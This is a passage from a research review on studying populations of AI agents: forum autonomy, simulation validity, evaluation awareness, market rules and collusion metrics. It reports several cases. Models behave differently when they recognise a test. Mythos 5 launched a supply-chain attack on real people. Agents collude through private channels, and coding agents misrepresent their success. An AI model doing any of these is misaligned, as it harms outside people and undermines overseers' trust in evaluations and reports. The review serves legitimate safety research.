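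Both limits are approximate. If an agent wakes on schedule and posts each time with probability p, its coefficient of variation over many posts is √(1 − p). This stays below 1, so skipped turns alone should not make an active agent look human-influenced. But it falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts more than three quarters of the times it wakes. Many agents that act alone but post selectively would therefore be placed in the middle group, so 15.3% is probably too low. An interruption, however, can make an agent that acts alone look human-influenced. Twenty gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours give a value of about 1.4.

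Li used a shutdown of about 44 hours to check the method. Afterwards, every agent needed a person's help to log in again. Among the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This confirms that irregular agents tended to have attentive operators, though not that the operators dictated their posts.

Li then traced six of the forum's most famous episodes to the accounts that had started them. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, one followed from the platform's own design, and one was mixed. Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments, with timing coordinated to within a second. This coordination was large in scale but looked like a bot farm, and the accounts' share of comments fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened.

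Later studies support this caution. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that operators write the files that determine an agent's views, style and topics, so a manipulative agent may simply be following its configuration. People got around the checks meant to keep them out and used the forum for spam and posts with hidden instructions to agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that strict instructions could change behaviour on the forum overnight, while agents mostly ignored gentler guidance. The agents' flattering tone and similar vocabulary stayed the same whatever the instructions, which suggests these traits came from the underlying models.

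That study found little real interaction. Agents rarely returned each other's attention and hardly ever argued, which the paper attributes partly to their lack of goals and lasting memory. The agents on OpenAI's message board, a much smaller group, shared a pressing goal and organised themselves within hours. The comparison is imperfect because the models and their training also differed, but it suggests that putting many agents in contact is not enough to make them collude.

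*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found more signs of social behaviour. Agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, objected when others broke a community's norms, and became more hostile in threads that began with hostile posts. However, an operator who sees that a post is popular may well prompt the agent to write another. Repeating the analysis with only the agents that posted on a regular schedule would help show whether the agents themselves were responding to the upvotes.

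## Why a simulated result may not carry over

Researchers control the conditions in a simulation, but the result may depend on something they introduced without noticing, or on the absence of something that a deployed population would have. Records of real agents avoid this problem, but they leave the causes of the agents' behaviour uncertain because nobody controlled the conditions.

### Results that come from the prompt

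*The PIMMUR Principles*, the audit of 576 simulations, sets six conditions for claiming that language models reproduce human social behaviour. The table shows the share of studies that met each condition, excluding those that reported too little to judge.

| Condition | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, personality or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures from the researcher | 92.6% |
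| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Most models cannot work out what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the result with data on real people, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

Of the 576 studies, 91.1% failed at least one condition, and only 14 met all six.

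To test whether these flaws affected results, the researchers repeated five published experiments without them. The fake-news study had told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the false story fell from 56% to 33%. Another study had found that agents' friendships follow a theory from social psychology, under which a friend's enemy becomes an enemy. Its prompt listed who liked whom, and the models often named the theory in their reasoning. When agents had to infer these relationships from conversation, the share of groups that fitted the theory fell from 61% to 34%.

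In a game of telephone, messages changed faster when the prompt no longer demanded accuracy. Agents also followed the majority less when they learned their peers' opinions through discussion instead of from a tally. Only the result on how friendship networks grow stayed the same, with a few agents still collecting far more friends than the rest.

These five cases can't show how much of the literature would fail, because the researchers chose them for breaking the condition on control or awareness. The score for minimal control is also uncertain, because the six language models that judged the prompts disagreed widely. GPT-5.6 Terra cleared 28% of the studies, and Gemini 3.7 Flash cleared 73%.

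The audit concerns claims about people and states that its principles do not apply to studies of how a group of machines behaves. For such studies, the profile condition may need reversing. A simulated town is unrealistic if all its residents think alike, but a company may deploy thousands of copies of one model. A forceful prompt may also be realistic. If businesses tell their agents to do whatever it takes to make money, as in the Vending-Bench prompt, an experiment with a neutral prompt would underestimate the risk. Researchers could settle this by collecting prompts from real operators and testing agents on a representative sample.

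### Agents that recognise the experiment

The same six models read each study's instructions and tried to name the experiment and its expected result. They succeeded in 65.2% of cases, and more often with social dilemmas and other strategic games. Only agents that run on language models have this problem.

Agents can behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task built to tempt models into cheating. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on a single task.

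Models can also behave worse when they suspect a test. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. Its targets were real people outside the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model appears to think nothing is real.

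A model's behavior in a test may depend more on what it thinks the test measures than on whether it suspects it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose did, and correct and incorrect descriptions of that purpose moved the results in opposite directions.

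A simulated market could therefore overstate or understate collusion. A seller that suspects a test of business skill may push prices up, while one that suspects a test of collusion may hold back. Developers do not always publish the information needed to correct for this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour.

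The best available check is to run the same market several times with different statements about its purpose. If prices hardly differ between runs, the agents' recognition of the experiment is probably not driving them. *The PIMMUR Principles* also suggests using models trained only on old texts, so that their training data contains nothing about the experiments. This could work for studies of human behaviour, but such models would be a poor substitute for the agents that companies deploy.

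### The rules of the market

Even with the right agents and a suitable prompt, the rules of the environment can determine the outcome. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) kept the agents' payoffs and general instructions the same and changed only how they traded. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades, with total gains of 70 + 45 + 5 = 120. Competition should lead to a price between 65 and 70.

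Four models each traded in ten markets under each rule, with five periods per market. The table shows the share of possible gains they achieved.

| Trading rule | How it works | All four models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | All agents submit sealed offers, and a program matches them | 88.6% | 100.0% | 63.8% |
| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive in random order and accept an offer, post one or pass | 71.5% | 35.2% | 81.4% |
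| Posted offers | Sellers name prices, and buyers choose one or pass | 66.5% | 68.2% | 54.8% |
| Posted bids | Buyers name prices, and sellers choose one or pass | 66.2% | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| Bilateral bargaining | Agents meet in random pairs, and each makes one proposal | 56.4% | 81.0% | 33.2% |

Gemini was the best of the four models in the call market and the worst in the continuous double auction. A study that used only one of these market types would have given a misleading idea of its ability.

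The rules also changed who gained. When sellers named the prices, buyers received 84% of the gains, and when buyers named them, sellers received 86%. Chupilkin suggests that the side naming prices often made generous offers to get them accepted. Prices were well above the competitive range when buyers named them, so a researcher who ran only that market might have suspected a sellers' cartel.

The rule about who names the price cannot be the whole explanation, because sellers also posted prices in the experiment by Fish and colleagues, and prices there were high. The two markets differed in many other ways, including how long they lasted and whether language models played the buyers. Chupilkin's experiment was small, with one set of values and costs, and did not test for collusion.

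This sensitivity to rules makes it hard to generalize about what agents do, but it can be useful to marketplace operators, who choose the rules and could compare several sets in simulation before launch. The comparison works only if the simulation reproduces details that researchers often treat as minor, such as the order in which agents act and what each agent can see.

### Agents that talk of colluding and agents that do it

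The choice of measurement can also decide whether researchers find collusion. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, score agents' actions and messages separately. Their agents work as a team, for example to divide up software jobs or schedule hospital patients, and a formula gives the team's joint reward. The researchers can therefore compare the actual result with the best possible one:

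regret = best joint reward − actual joint reward.

High regret might only mean that the team worked badly, much as Q-learning sellers can keep prices high through poor exploration. The researchers therefore also calculate each agent's own regret, which is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. They then compare the suspected colluders with the rest of the team:

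coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the suspected colluders.

If each colluder falls 1 point short of its best result and each of the others falls 4 points short, the coalition advantage is 3.

A language model separately rates the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. On a sample of 36 transcripts, it agreed with the consensus of human raters about as well as an individual rater did.

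In the main experiment, two randomly chosen agents received a private channel. Their instructions did not suggest colluding. Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models, each with and without the channel. With the channel, the pair's advantage increased for 11 models (57.9%), but the message score rose by at least 1 point for only two (10.5%). They interpret this as hidden collusion, in which agents act together without saying so.

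However, a channel with no effect would still appear to increase the advantage in about half the models, and chance would produce 11 or more out of 19 about one time in three. The averages across all models are more informative, and they suggest the opposite pattern. Messages looked reliably more collusive with the private channel, with the message score rising by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true change could easily be zero, and the results don't show a reliable increase in collusive action.

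One model, GPT-4.1 mini, gained a significant advantage in a longer test with 50 pairs of runs, but the researchers treat this result as exploratory because they had selected the model for its already large effect.

Even the increase in talk may be partly harmless. On one version of the scale, a score of 2 includes coordination that could be normal cooperation. In an example conversation, one agent suggests that the two take different jobs to avoid duplicating work. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having an extra channel. Testing a second channel that the whole team could read would help to separate the two effects.

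When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own combined reward, its advantage increased with 15 of the 19 models. Some agents still colluded only "on paper": they planned to favour each other, then chose actions that did not. Agents running on Kimi K2 gained no significant advantage even when they could choose first. Counting only messages would overstate the harm in these cases, as it would for the vending-machine agreements. But measuring only actions would miss the attempts, which might succeed with a more capable model.

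The method is harder to apply outside a simulation because researchers need to know which agents to suspect and have a formula for the best outcome. They had neither in advance for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The tasks also consist of a single decision after a discussion, so they cannot show whether a coalition would last for weeks.

### What simulated populations lack

Lee and colleagues propose four properties that a population of agents needs before it counts as a society:

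- **Individualised objectives:** each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even when these conflict with the system's goal.
- **Rules and governance:** agents share rules, with ways to settle conflicts and consequences for violations.
- **Autonomy:** agents make their own decisions and do not merely carry out their operators' fixed strategies.
- **Scale and complexity:** a large population interacts over a long time.

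They argue that no existing system fully has all four. The table summarises their assessment of several well-known systems, including AgentSociety, a social simulation with 10,000 agents.

| System | What it lacks |
|---|---|
| Smallville | Individual objectives, scale |
| AgentSociety | Individual objectives, governance that can change |
| An early naming game | Individual objectives, complexity |
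| Market division between two firms | Scale, open-ended choices |
| Moltbook | Clear evidence of individual objectives and autonomy |

The systems that give agents conflicting interests are small, and the large ones either give agents little to compete over or leave their interests unclear. This gap matters for forecasting collusion because a large marketplace would have both many agents and strong conflicts of interest.

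Real deployments also have features beyond the four properties, such as legal liability. A firm whose agent fixes prices may face fines, which gives it a reason to forbid collusion, or at least to avoid leaving evidence. Agrawal and colleagues threatened simulated sellers with the loss of their licences, but no owner stood to lose anything.

Owners can also override their agents, as people did in the laboratory pricing experiment. But an owner who profits from high prices may prefer not to interfere, so human control does not necessarily protect customers.

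Outside simulations, owners also replace their agents and switch models. This kind of turnover weakened collusion among Q-learning sellers, but it might matter less with language models, since a new agent could run on the same model as the one it replaced and read that agent's notes. Researchers could test this by replacing sellers midway through a run, sometimes with a copy and sometimes with a different model.

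### Possibilities, mechanisms and rates

Social scientists were arguing about how to validate agent simulations long before language models existed. In the early 1970s, Thomas Schelling simulated how neighbourhoods become segregated when residents avoid living near another group. His simulation identifies one possible cause but leaves out others, such as housing discrimination. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, explain that such simulations can show a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that it is necessary. A model with enough adjustable parts can also fit almost any data.

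Language models will probably make simulations harder to validate, according to a review of 35 papers described in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026). The same prompt can produce different answers, and researchers can rarely tell why. A model may also reproduce events from its training data instead of simulating them. Many studies nevertheless rely on whether the agents seem believable, which was the main test in 22 of the 35 papers.

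Larooij and Törnberg draw on an older standard, operational validity, under which a model's output must be accurate enough for its intended purpose, so the purpose determines what evidence a simulation needs. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* distinguishes between producing a phenomenon, predicting it and explaining it through a plausible mechanism. A researcher who only wants predictions can accept a mechanism that nobody understands if the predictions come true. But someone who wants to know what would happen under new conditions needs a plausible mechanism, and believable agents do not guarantee one.

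Researchers disagree about how much simulations can contribute in the meantime. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) argues that they can already help screen and compare possible mechanisms. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) takes a stricter view, judging by its title. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes practical checks, such as varying the prompt and comparing both individual actions and overall patterns with real social-media records.

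Part of this criticism does not apply to simulations of AI populations. A language model that plays a voter imitates a person, but one that plays a pricing agent may be the same model a firm will use. The simulation still has to match the rest of the deployment, and its results may not hold for the next model release.

A single simulation run can show that collusion or deception is possible, but evidence of how they arise requires an intervention, such as a forced price cut. Claims about how often they occur require a comparison with real deployments, and none of the simulation studies described so far published a forecast and then checked it against a real deployment.

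### What a predictive test would need

Suppose a marketplace plans to let sellers' agents set prices. Before launch, researchers would publish a forecast, such as the share of product categories in which prices will stay at least 10% above a competitive benchmark for a month. They would include a margin of error and specify how to calculate the benchmark, so they could not choose a more convenient measure afterwards.

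They would also need many independent runs. If a serious failure occurs in 2% of runs, it takes about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating the rate precisely would take considerably more.

The runs should vary the number of sellers and the mix of models. They could, for example, use 5, 50 and 500 sellers, either all copies of one model or a mixture like the one expected in the marketplace. If the results still change sharply between the two largest sizes, extrapolating to thousands of sellers would be risky. Where owners copy successful prompts, the researchers would also need a control in which owners copy prompts at random.

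After launch, they would compare the forecast with the marketplace's records of prices, costs, messages and models. To be useful, the forecast should be more accurate than a simple guess, such as that new agents will behave as the previous ones did.

Developers have begun to do something similar for individual models. OpenAI's *predicting llm safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a method for estimating how a new model would behave in use, starting from real conversations with identifying details removed. Researchers have also collected field data on individual agents. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

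Replaying a recorded population with a new agent in it is harder than replaying a conversation. Once the new agent acts differently from the one in the records, the other agents would respond differently too, so their recorded responses would no longer apply. Researchers would have to simulate every agent, which requires knowing how each one was set up.

Limited access to data also makes it hard for outsiders to check a simulation's forecasts. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot see private user conversations. Prices are less sensitive, and a reporting requirement like the one for German petrol stations would let outsiders check price forecasts, but not forecasts of what the agents say to each other.
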